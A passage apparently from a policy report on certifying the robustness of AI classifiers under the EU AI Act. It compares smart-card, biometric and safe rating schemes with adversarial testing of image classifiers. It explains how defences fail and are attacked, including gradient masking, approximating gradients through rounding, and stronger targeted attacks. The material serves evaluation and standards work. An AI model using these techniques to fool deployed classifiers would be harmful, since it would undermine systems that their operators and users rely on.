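| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Inside knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Devices used up | fewer than 10: 0 | fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | restricted: 2 | not applicable |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Roche started by finding a card from another manufacturer, Feitian, with a similar Infineon chip that he could program himself. This accounts for the 2 points for open samples, which ENISA gives when such a substitute is on public sale but people don't generally know that it would work.

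The total is 24, well below the 31 required for the highest level. If repeating the attack also took an expert, the total would be 26, still too low. Now that the method is public, a proficient person might need less than a week to adapt it to a similar chip. Finding the attack would then score only 7 points, and the total would fall to 16, the lowest that qualifies for a rating.

Others have already tried to repeat the attack. The security company NCC Group received a request to duplicate it in late 2024, within months of the attack's publication (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*).

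EUCLEAK shows that a rating has the same one-sided error as attacked accuracy. The laboratory reports how much effort the easiest attack it found requires, but an easier one may exist. The eighty evaluations were probably far from independent, so they are weaker evidence against an easier attack than their number suggests. When a laboratory evaluates a product that contains a certified chip, it relies on the chip's earlier evaluation, and ENISA tells it not to repeat that work. AI products built on the same general-purpose model could share an overlooked weakness in the same way.

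The episode also gives the approach some support, because an attack score describes a partial failure better than a pass or fail would. The certified chips were weaker than their certificates implied, but the attack still takes physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and skill. NinjaLab advises that using an affected YubiKey is safer than using no such device.

However, certification can delay repairs. When NinjaLab published its findings, Infineon had a patch, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A customer who insisted on a certified version would have had to wait for the fix. This problem could be much worse for AI providers, who may retrain a model every few weeks. Pascu lists retraining among the challenges for certification.

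### Biometric readers

Smart card certifiers look for the cheapest way to extract a secret. A face or fingerprint reader can also fail occasionally without being useless, which makes it more like a classifier. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing whether biometric readers detect fakes, therefore uses error rates, with a separate one for each type of fake:

error rate for one type = fakes of that type accepted as genuine / fakes of that type presented

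In a hypothetical test, a laboratory presents a face reader with 150 printed photographs, 150 videos on a screen and 150 silicone masks. The reader accepts none of the photographs, 3 of the videos and 30 of the masks. It accepts 7.3% of the fakes overall, but the figure that matters is the 20% for masks, because an attacker can choose to use a mask. The standard has testers report the worst rate among the types of fake at a given attack potential. Testers also report how often the reader rejects real people as fakes, since a reader that rejected everybody would otherwise get a perfect score.

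A laboratory could report attacks on a classifier in the same way, with separate results for faint noise, stickers and printed patterns.

The standard has no pass mark and no complete list of fakes, so each certification scheme has to supply both. The results also depend on how skilled the makers of the fakes are. If a reader rejects all 150 masks, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the reader accepts fewer than 2% of masks like these, but it might accept far more masks from a more skilled maker.

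Biometric testing is probably the closest existing model for testing AI, because many biometric readers use a neural network to detect fakes, so laboratories already test some AI products against human attackers. But these tests use physical fakes held up to the sensor, and an attacker who can calculate gradients may find inputs that no mask maker would think of.

### Safes

The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, turns a break-in into a number. Testers study the manufacturer's drawings, choose the attack that they expect to be quickest, and try it with real tools. Each tool has a coefficient, which is higher for more powerful tools, and a basic value that counts once however long the tool is in use. The result is in resistance units:

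resistance = sum of (minutes of work × tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

Suppose, using invented figures, that the team cuts for 6 minutes with a grinder whose coefficient is 7.5, then works for 3 minutes with a crowbar whose coefficient is 5, and that the two tools' basic values add up to 10. The attack scores 45 + 15 + 10 = 70 units. A safe needs at least 50 units against complete access for grade I and 80 for grade II, so this safe could reach grade I at most. A separate, lower requirement applies to making a hole big enough to reach through.

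As with smart cards, the lowest-scoring attack determines a safe's rating. The testers also know the design, so the result doesn't depend on keeping the drawings secret. The standard can adapt to new tools. For example, it has a separate marking for safes that resist diamond core drills.

The score is meaningful because every burglar has to repeat the tester's work. Somebody who has watched a video of the test still needs to bring a grinder and spend several minutes cutting steel. Once someone has worked out an attack on software, though, others can usually reuse it without repeating the work.

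### A fixed test for leaking chips

Expert attacks are expensive and their results depend on who carries them out, so a set procedure is an appealing replacement. ISO/IEC 17825 provides one for some side-channel attacks, in which a device reveals secrets through its timing, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. EUCLEAK is an attack of this kind.

For certain kinds of encryption, the laboratory doesn't try to extract a key at all. It records the device's power consumption many times while the device encrypts one fixed message, and again while it encrypts random messages. At each moment of the recording, it compares the two averages:

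t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recordings. If the device handles both kinds of message alike, t should stay near zero. Testers usually treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of a leak. The laboratory needs less specialised knowledge for this test than for an attack, and it can describe the procedure exactly.

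In 2019, Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald examined the 2016 edition of the standard and found serious problems with its statistics. They also questioned whether a test that only detects leaks can show that a device is secure. A revised edition appeared in 2024.

Part of the difficulty is that t grows with the square root of the number of recordings. A small leak that produces a t of about 2 with 10,000 recordings would pass, but with 100,000 recordings it would produce a t of about 6.3 and fail. The standard has to set a fixed number of recordings, while an attacker can keep recording. The test can also fail a secure product, because a leak it detects may be useless for extracting a key.

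AutoAttack involves a similar trade-off, replacing the expert's judgement with a procedure that others can repeat. But fixed tests can catch flaws that experts miss. A routine check that secret data never affects an operation's timing might well have caught the flaw behind EUCLEAK. It would make sense to require a fixed test as a minimum and an expert attack to determine the rating.

### Scoring an attack on a classifier

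The smart card table was not designed for AI, but applying it to the earlier image classifier shows where the two differ. Suppose the provider guards the model's parameters closely and an attacker bribes an employee for them, which scores 6 points for inside knowledge. The attacker then runs PGD for less than an hour (0 points) with published software (2 points for proficiency) on a graphics card, which ENISA counts as standard equipment (1 point). Finding the attack therefore scores 9 points. Somebody with no expertise can repeat it by uploading the altered picture from an ordinary computer, which adds 2 points. The total of 11 is too low for any rating.

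If the defence were strong enough that an expert needed more than a month to design an adaptive attack, the total would rise to 19, which still corresponds only to "basic" attackers.

The scores are low largely because the attack is easy to copy. ENISA gives no points for repeating an attack if the attacker has already extracted a master key that all the cards share. Copies of a classifier similarly share the same parameters, so a picture that fools one will normally fool the others. The attacker may not even need the parameters, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, much as Roche could learn about the YubiKey from a different manufacturer's card.

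Copying is harder in some cases. A printed pattern has to work at different distances and in different light, and an attacker impersonating a particular person may need a new search for each target. The provider of an online system can also change every copy of the model overnight, whereas a bank has to replace its cards. ENISA considers an attack impractical if extracting a card's key takes a week but the bank deactivates lost cards within days. A provider that could detect and block each new adversarial picture as quickly might make the same argument, though it would need evidence that its detection worked.

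Success is also harder to define for AI. A smart card attack succeeds when the attacker gets the key, but the classifier in the example mislabels 8% of pictures even without an attacker, so an error alone doesn't show that an attack worked. A certificate would have to state a specific goal, such as getting a given person's face accepted as somebody else's, and how often the attack must achieve it to count as a success.

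*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the risk of attacks that poison training data, concludes that a single total cannot represent an attacker's effort, and instead uses four values that have to be interpreted individually. Adding points implies, for instance, that an expensive microscope can substitute for a month of work, and the point values that set this equivalence come from experience with smart cards.

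A young technology may lack that experience. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) applied the Common Criteria factors to quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys, but left out elapsed time. The paper predicted that this factor would become well defined only once the products were in use on real networks.

### Automated attackers

The scores also assume that skilled attackers are scarce. ENISA's definition of an expert includes being able to implement an attack from a published paper, which AI coding agents can now often do. The Vibecheck verifier's developers used such an agent, and attackers can too.

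An agent could greatly lower a product's rating. The easiest attack on a product might score 33 because it takes an expert more than a month to find and an expert to repeat. If an agent lets somebody with no expertise find it in less than a day and repeat it just as easily, the score drops by 13 points to 20. Although the product itself would not have changed, it would go from resisting "high" attackers to resisting only "basic" ones.

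Certifiers are aware of the problem. A panel at the 2026 ICCC, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, included AI's effect on the calculation of attack potential among its topics. *Graph of Effort* (2025) proposes a separate measure of how much effort it takes an attacker to use AI. The measure depends first on whether suitable tools or models already exist and, if not, on whether the attacker could train a model with available data.

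A certification body could update the points for expertise and time once a year, but a certificate valid for five years would still rest on the old points. The body could instead have laboratories run the best available attack agents and score the computing cost, which is easier to measure than expertise. That cost would also need regular updates, because it falls as models improve.

### No agreed list of attacks

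AI has several general lists of attacks but no equivalent of the smart card catalogue. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) summarises four of these lists. One, from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by factors such as the attacker's objectives and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by an American research organisation, arranges them by tactic and technique. The other two are top-ten lists from OWASP, a software security foundation, one for machine learning in general and one for language models.

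These lists are useful for planning, but they don't oblige a laboratory to try anything. OWASP's machine-learning list puts all adversarial examples under a single entry, "input manipulation". Smart card evaluators get much more detailed guidance, including examples of how to score particular attacks.

Existing AI standards don't fill the gap either. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), prepared for a European research project on AI in safety-critical products, covers 886 standards. It selects the first two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 for closer study because they apply directly to assessing the robustness of neural networks. These parts deal with how a network responds to changes in its input and do not score an attacker's effort.

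Somebody could write a catalogue of attacks for AI, but it would be harder to maintain than the one for smart cards. Smart cards are fairly similar, and a small group of companies and laboratories share what they learn from attacking them. High-risk AI ranges from face recognition to recruitment software, and an attack on one may be meaningless for the other. Researchers have also broken many AI defences with attacks designed for each one, so evaluators would need time to develop their own attacks even with a good catalogue.

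## The case for requiring a documented process instead of a score

Different products, such as face recognition and recruitment software, may need different test attacks and pass marks, so supporters of a documented process would leave the score out of the law. The provider would have to work out who might attack its system and how, test the system against those attacks, fix or explain the failures, and keep records that an assessor can check.

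The main argument comes from Tamponi and colleagues, who distinguish between the "robustness of what" (the performance that must stay stable) and the "robustness to what" (the changes it must withstand). Both depend on the system's purpose, its data and its type of model. Noise and blur are natural tests for pictures, but for text a tester would try typing errors, substituted words and changes of style. A limit of 4/255 per pixel can't be applied to these changes in text. The acceptable loss of performance also varies, and is smaller for clinical decisions than for many other uses.

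Even similar products can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first network detects kidney cancer in images of stained tissue, and its researchers attacked it with six methods, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The second detects signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and, without attacking it, checked whether it still worked on American ones. A pass mark under AutoAttack would be relevant to the first network but would miss the problem the second group was testing for.

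The comparison supports only a narrower claim, that the attacks, the budget and the pass mark should differ between products. The two studies differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Someone could run PGD on chest X-rays too, and a person hoping to defraud an insurer might have a reason to. The AI Act also covers unfamiliar conditions and attackers in separate paragraphs, so the X-ray network may well need both kinds of test.

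A fixed number also goes out of date. Committees need years to write a European standard, and Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A rule such as "test against the strongest published attacks that suit the product" stays current without a new vote, because the provider has to look up the attacks for each test.

An assessor can check a documented process without a universal score. For the earlier declaration of 60% at 4/255, the assessor could ask why the provider chose 4/255, who would want to fool the classifier, whether the tests used the model's gradients, and why the tests left out stickers. A provider that had tested only random noise would have no good answer to the question about gradients, even if its score was high.

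### The draft cybersecurity standard

prEN 18282, the draft European standard for Article 15(5), mostly takes this route. Its clauses follow the order of a risk assessment. The provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines which risks matter, selects measures, tests the system and documents the work. For adversarial examples, the measures follow the Act's list, which runs from preventing attacks to controlling their effects. The provider must therefore also think about what happens after an attack succeeds, which a robustness score doesn't measure.

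The draft has a clause on testing, with subclauses on identifying relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows, all of which a metrologist would look for. Another subclause covers acceptance criteria. According to the contents list, the material on adversarial testing fits on pages 37 and 38. The acceptance criteria come after all the kinds of test and share page 39 with four other headings. The free sample ends on page 13, and DIN sells the full draft from €149.80, so the public has to pay to find out whether the criteria contain any numbers.

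The draft has no normative references (other standards that it makes part of its own requirements), so it doesn't require anyone to follow ISO/IEC 24029 or any other outside test method. If the committee wants laboratories to use a particular procedure, it has to set out that procedure in the standard itself.

The committee claims in the scope to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". This claim covers only single solutions and their goals. A filter could achieve the goal of detecting one kind of manipulated image while the system as a whole remained easy to fool.

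The introduction also sets out principles for interpreting the whole document, and Principle 3 fits awkwardly with objective criteria. It lets a provider use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible, since a technique that works for image classifiers may not exist for recruitment software. But two assessors could easily disagree about what is reasonably attainable for a small company, and the provider writes the justification. Tamponi and colleagues report that the checklist for assessing harmonised standards calls for mandatory parts that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Whoever applies that checklist to the final text may well question Principle 3.

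Principle 4 is easier to defend. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. This is true, and it is compatible with objective criteria. The grades given to safes, for example, are objective but do not guarantee that a safe will withstand every attack.

The draft's definitions are too loose for a test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't define "small". A large sticker may not count as a small perturbation, though the Act clearly covers it because the Act's description has no size limit. The draft could still cover the sticker under "model evasion", which it defines as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no condition on size.

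*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an overview of the planned standards from the month before the draft went out for comment, describes prEN 18282 as a "cybersecurity threat framework". That seems a fair description of the draft's public pages, which contain a good outline for thinking about attacks but no test that a second laboratory could repeat.

### General rules with specific ones underneath

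Tamponi and colleagues would probably not be satisfied with a general framework alone. They argue that standards covering all kinds of AI leave so much room for interpretation that they could lead to "superficial compliance". They also consider it hardly feasible to write a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", as a 2024 brief by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, asks.

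One proposal has several layers. General standards would define terms and principles. Standards for each field, such as medical imaging, would list the changes a system in that field is likely to encounter, with their causes and possible remedies. The layer below would be a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. The standards organisations would maintain it, and providers could propose new methods and share their experience.

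*AI Agents Under EU Law* lists two more specific standards that are in development, one on evaluating computer vision and another on evaluating language processing. But these divide AI by technology rather than by use, so the computer vision standard would cover both a kidney cancer detector and a face reader.

The repository would only partly solve the problem of ageing. Tamponi and colleagues intend the providers' contributions to be informative until the next official update, so following a new entry would not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Providers would also have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass.

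The proposal supports the process approach less than its starting point suggests. Tamponi and colleagues want each field's standards to turn legal duties into measurable criteria, and they want guidance on acceptable thresholds. Someone would still have to choose a budget and a pass mark for medical imaging, and another for face recognition. Robustness depends on context, which is a good argument against one number for all products, but it is as compatible with a separate number for each field as with a documented process.

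### Forty-four requirements for an audit

To judge a provider's work, assessors need to know what good work looks like. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to define this in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, deriving 43 requirements from 74 studies selected from 2,890 records. They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement and received 128 usable responses. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% expressed agreement or strong agreement. They added a 44th requirement, on dependence on outside models, data and services, after two respondents raised the issue.

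In this scheme, the provider starts with a claim that names the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports that claim. Among other things, the 44 requirements call for

- a justification for anything left out of the scope
- an independent review with enough access to the system
- additional test methods where one is not enough
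- a new assessment when the data, the model or the attacks change.

An auditor who applied these to the 60% declaration would probably find the most obvious gaps. For instance, the declaration specifies the budget but not the attacker's access.

The survey is weak evidence that such audits work. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and only 8.31% replied. Respondents could also easily agree that somebody should check the test data for errors. The literature search accepted only studies that mentioned practitioners or similar groups together with interviews or surveys, so it may have missed much of the technical research on attacks. Most importantly, nobody has yet evaluated the 44 requirements in real robustness audits, as Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge. This means an audit could satisfy all of them and still fail to distinguish a robust product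 from a fragile one.

Two of the requirements also conflict. One calls for standardised metrics, so that results are comparable across systems and audits, and the other calls for tests and thresholds that suit each field. Owotogbe and colleagues reduce the conflict by asking for the same measures only when auditors assess similar claims. Someone still has to decide which claims are similar, for example whether a claim about kidney cancer is similar to one about tuberculosis.

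### Good records for a fragile product

A company can follow a process perfectly and still sell a product that is easy to fool. Suppose a company identifies faint noise as the main threat, runs PGD with 20 steps, records 65% accuracy under attack, and explains that stronger tests would cost too much. Every statement in the file is true, and an assessor finds it complete. A month later, a student runs a better attack and the accuracy falls to 10%.

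The incentives can make this worse, because a provider that hires excellent attackers will have more failures to explain than one that hires poor attackers. An assessor can correct for this only by knowing enough about attacks to recognise a weak test, which takes much the same expertise that an attack laboratory needs.

The checks proposed for the AI Act in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the risk. The paper divides them into controls, which examine a company's processes, and tests, which examine how the system behaves. It treats the two as complementary, because controls establish accountability while tests provide empirical evidence. But the only check under "robustness to attacks" is whether the provider conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. Although the paper classifies this check as a test,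 an assessor could complete it without learning how often the attacks succeeded.

Medical devices provide a well-known warning about relying on process audits. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had repeatedly audited and approved PIP's quality system. PIP had deceived the auditors rather than faithfully following its process, but a laboratory that cut open a few implants from the shelves might still have caught the fraud years earlier. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the rules of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to examine the devices themselves or make unannounced visits.

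### Management systems and product tests

A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation, so one certificate can cover products of very different quality. The first European standard published for the AI Act is of this kind. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes its benefit as "translating legal requirements into practical processes which can be verified".

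EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. When the draft came out, Adam Leon Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that its drafters intended it to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard therefore still has to show that its classifier resists attacks, as Article 15 requires.

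The standard seems more closely tied to individual products than its predecessors. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, Article 17 requires design, verification and validation for each AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, the older international standard for AI management, sets requirements only for processes, and organisations can choose which controls to apply. Smith adds that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act. A fragile classifier could therefore count as a quality failure, but someone would have to test it with attacks to detect the fragility.

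Supporters of a documented process can reply that many product laws require both a documented process and testing. In the EU, a manufacturer of shop scales has a notified body examine and test a specimen of the design. For the scales that follow, the manufacturer may rely on a quality system that the notified body audits. That system only has to ensure that later scales match the one that passed. Copies of a classifier normally match anyway, so a quality system for AI has to ensure that the first copy is good, which is harder and can't be established by a process alone.

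After the PIP scandal, EU legislators combined product tests with process audits. Notified bodies for medical devices must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, and must normally test a sample of devices during those visits.

The rules for cars are a closer precedent because they deal with attackers. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and an approval for each type of vehicle. The approval authority or its technical service must test a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. This test catches missing protections, but it doesn't necessarily measure how strong an attack the existing ones withstand.

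The Cyber Resilience Act also combines the two. In *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) prepared a security monitoring product for that law in six steps, from classifying the product to assembling an "audit pack". They traced the product's risks through controls and policies to the law's objectives, which helps an assessor spot a risk that nobody has dealt with. Besides such process duties, the law requires that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. It is unclear how this applies to a classifier whose provider knows that an attack succeeds on 270 of 1,000 images. This probably depends on whether an attacker could use the weakness under practical conditions, which again requires a test.

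The AI Act already goes some way towards combining a documented process with a score. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A standard could build on this by requiring the provider to fix its attacks, budget and threshold before testing, log every attack it runs, and make the model version and test images available to the authority. The authority could then repeat the test and add attacks of its own. The provider would still choose its own threshold, such as 60%, but it could no longer lower it to 50% after seeing the results or leave out an attack because it had succeeded.

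## Does a robustness result survive a stronger attack?

An authority that repeats a provider's test and adds new attacks may get a lower score. The size of the drop matters a great deal in choosing between the four answers. If further attacks hardly lower the score after one competent attack, a standard can prescribe that attack and accept a small error. If scores keep falling as attackers improve, a product that passes this year may fail next year without having changed, which makes the case for proofs, or for experts who attack each product afresh, much stronger.

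Researchers have attacked each other's defences for years, and new kinds of defence have held up very poorly. However, robustness scores for one family of image classifiers have barely changed since 2020.

### Gradient masking

Many of the worst overestimates are caused by gradient masking. Some defences make the gradient that PGD follows unreliable without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails and the score looks excellent, but an attacker who searches in another way can still find those examples.

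Suppose a provider rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. Values of 100, 101 and 102 all become 96. A tiny change to the value has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 4 can raise 101 to 105, which rounds to 112. Rounding has turned a change of 4 into a change of 16, so the product may be easier to fool than before, even though its score under PGD has gone up.

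Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get round this kind of defence. The attacker sends the picture through the rounding as usual, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had left the picture unchanged. With g for the rounding and f for the network:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

This works because a rounded picture still looks much like the original. The approximation is crude, but over many small steps it usually leads to an adversarial example.

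Two other kinds of defence also interfere with the gradients an attacker uses. If the product alters each picture at random before classifying it, a single gradient is mostly noise, so the attacker has to average the gradients from many random draws. If the product runs a long optimisation loop on each picture, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control on the way back through it. The attacker then rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop.

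A provider can mask gradients unintentionally. The classifier with multiplied scores, described earlier, masks them only because of the limits of computer arithmetic. An honest provider can therefore run PGD, get a misleadingly high robustness score and believe it.

### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attackers without offering a proof. These included one method proposed for detecting adversarial examples. This is a good design because the attackers didn't choose the easy targets. They also kept to the threat model in each paper, so they could not succeed simply by changing the pictures more than it allowed.

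Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partially broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. These figures are for each defence on its own, although some of the papers also proposed combining their defence with other training methods.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it to label the altered pictures correctly. With θ for the network's parameters, x for a training picture with correct label y, and δ for the attacker's change, they look for

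the θ that minimises the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over all δ within the budget, of the model's error on x + δ ]

In practice, adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to approximate the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The best-known version, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims. The other version kept only 15% accuracy, at half that budget.

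### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers have started to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and got round every one, cutting its accuracy under attack well below the published figure. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of a model without the defence. They shared their results with the developers of all thirteen. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

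One of these defences masks the gradient by design. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the picture then changes which outputs are kept, and the scores jump so erratically that the gradient is useless.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. The developers had often tested their defences with attacks designed for earlier ones, without adapting them. Others used attacks that maximised a quantity that did not correspond to a wrong label, so even a perfect search could have failed to produce one. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training, but used such a weak attack in training that the resulting model was less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

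The failure of all thirteen defences is strong evidence that a developer's own adaptive test is a poor guide to robustness, even after expert reviewers have accepted it. This matters under the AI Act, where most providers assess themselves. The result does not show what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out any that seemed likely to fail in the same way as another. They did report every defence they had initially selected, so they did not hide any failed attacks.

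### More than fifty models under one program

The two studies relied on experts who designed a separate attack for each defence. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on every deterministic model, which is closer to what a test laboratory would do. They compared the results for 49 such models with the accuracy the developers had published.

AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than published for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8 of those. In the worst case visible in the results, AutoAttack reduced a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from the published 64.25% to zero. Models that made random choices did little better, with published figures more than 10 points too high in seven of nine tests.

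AutoAttack lowered the reported robustness figure for every model but one, and for that model its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The model's developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD attack, which takes far more computing than AutoAttack.

Models with ordinary adversarial training mostly lost 3 to 5 percentage points. The classifier by Madry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, a noticeable but limited error. Some of the other differences arose because a few developers had used only part of the test images. Several teams never supplied their models, so the sample may well make the field look more robust than a complete one would have.

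This record mostly compares a poor first test with a better second one, although people often take it to mean that no robustness score can be trusted. A law that prescribed AutoAttack would start from the second test's score, so the relevant evidence is how much further that score falls under stronger attacks.

### Scores since 2020

Several teams have tried to beat AutoAttack, and on adversarially trained classifiers they have gained very little.

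Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, built an attack that records which starting directions led to wrong labels on a particular model and uses them more often in later attempts. It also stops attacking the hardest pictures and spends the time on the others. It found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 models, but the average difference was 0.1 points. The table shows four of the models, all trained on CIFAR-10, under the paper's short names.

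| Model | Published claim | AutoAttack | Attack by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 53.01% |
| Pre-training | 57.40% | 54.92% | 54.76% |
| Interpolation | 68.70% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
| Regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.89% |

After the first competent attack, scores changed little in later tests, even for the defences with hugely exaggerated claims. Those defences did lose somewhat more than the others, so a model whose score has already collapsed once is worth testing again.

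Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, found a real gap in AutoAttack and closed it. AutoAttack aims only at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach, because its score may rise slowly as the picture changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore divide the gap between the two scores by the speed at which it closes:

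(score of the wrong class − score of the correct class) / size of the difference between their gradients

Melamed and colleagues calculate this for the 100 highest-scoring classes and target the best nine. In one example, the attack succeeded with the class that had only the 52nd-highest score. On nine leading models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the new attack broke every image that AutoAttack had broken and a few more, lowering accuracy by a further 0 to 0.07 points. When they ranked all 1,000 classes on one of the ImageNet models instead of the top 100, accuracy stayed at 59.84%.

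Smaller checks gave similar results. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) added another attack to AutoAttack, and measured robustness fell by 0.01 to 0.02 points. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) ran an extended version of AutoAttack that took more than five times as much computing, and the attack success rate rose by 0.08 points.

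These results are more convincing than if defenders had produced them all. Liu and Melamed and their colleagues wanted to show that their attacks were better than AutoAttack, so they had an incentive to find a large drop.

In 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* compared new combinations of attacks with AutoAttack on 30 models, using 1,000 images for each. The combinations were built on 17 of the models and then tested on the other 13. Under ℓ∞, the distance in the provider's declaration, they were weaker than AutoAttack on those 13 by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The largest gain over AutoAttack on any of the 30 models was half a percentage point, or five images.

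Under ℓ2, however, the new attacks lowered the scores of the 13 models by 1.5 points on average, and one ImageNet model dropped from 20.3% to 15.5%. Every model that lost a point or more had been adversarially trained only for ℓ∞, while the scores of the four models trained specifically for ℓ2 changed by at most 0.1 points. A score therefore seems more likely to stay stable under new attacks when the test uses the distance that the developers trained for. A standard that set a budget under two distances would need separate evidence for each.

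Suppose the provider in the running example gave its classifier ordinary adversarial training for ℓ∞ and measured the 65% with AutoAttack. Judging by this record, a stronger attack of a known kind would probably succeed on one or two more of the 1,000 images, far too few to refute the declared 60%.

### How far the good record reaches

A stable score does not prove that no stronger attack could lower it. Most of the newer attacks follow gradients, as AutoAttack mostly does, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Networks in the VNN-COMP competition that contain deliberately hidden adversarial examples show that this can happen. A mathematical proof does rule out a large drop for one classifier of handwritten digits, which Croce and Hein tested. It scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and had a verified lower bound of 93.32%, so no attack within the same perturbation budget can lower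 its score by more than another 0.64 percentage points. But its developers had trained it to be easy to verify, and nobody has a comparably tight bound for the large adversarially trained networks at the top of the rankings.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Auto-ART* cites Li and colleagues, who found gradient masking in models trained with TRADES, one of the most established methods, under certain settings for batch size, learning rate and one other parameter. An authority therefore could not approve a product just because its documentation mentions the method.

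Newer defences have also proved less robust than first reported. Some products use a diffusion model, the type of image generator mentioned earlier, to clean each picture before classifying it. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found that developers had overestimated the robustness of this approach because they calculated the gradients wrongly and ran the random cleaning only once per picture. Versions that clean a picture several times and take a majority vote also failed. Athalye and colleagues had described much the same mistake years before.

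A short checklist may not be enough for a laboratory to detect masking. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, but cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat passing the checklist as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the checklist is not conclusive.

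If AutoAttack became compulsory, developers could also tailor their designs to it. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the models in their ranking partly to prevent this. They also promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with a similar amount of computation. In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* still described AutoAttack as the basis of the ranking. AutoAttack has lasted a long time for a test in this field, but the ranking bans designs that are hard to attack, which keeps out the most difficult cases.

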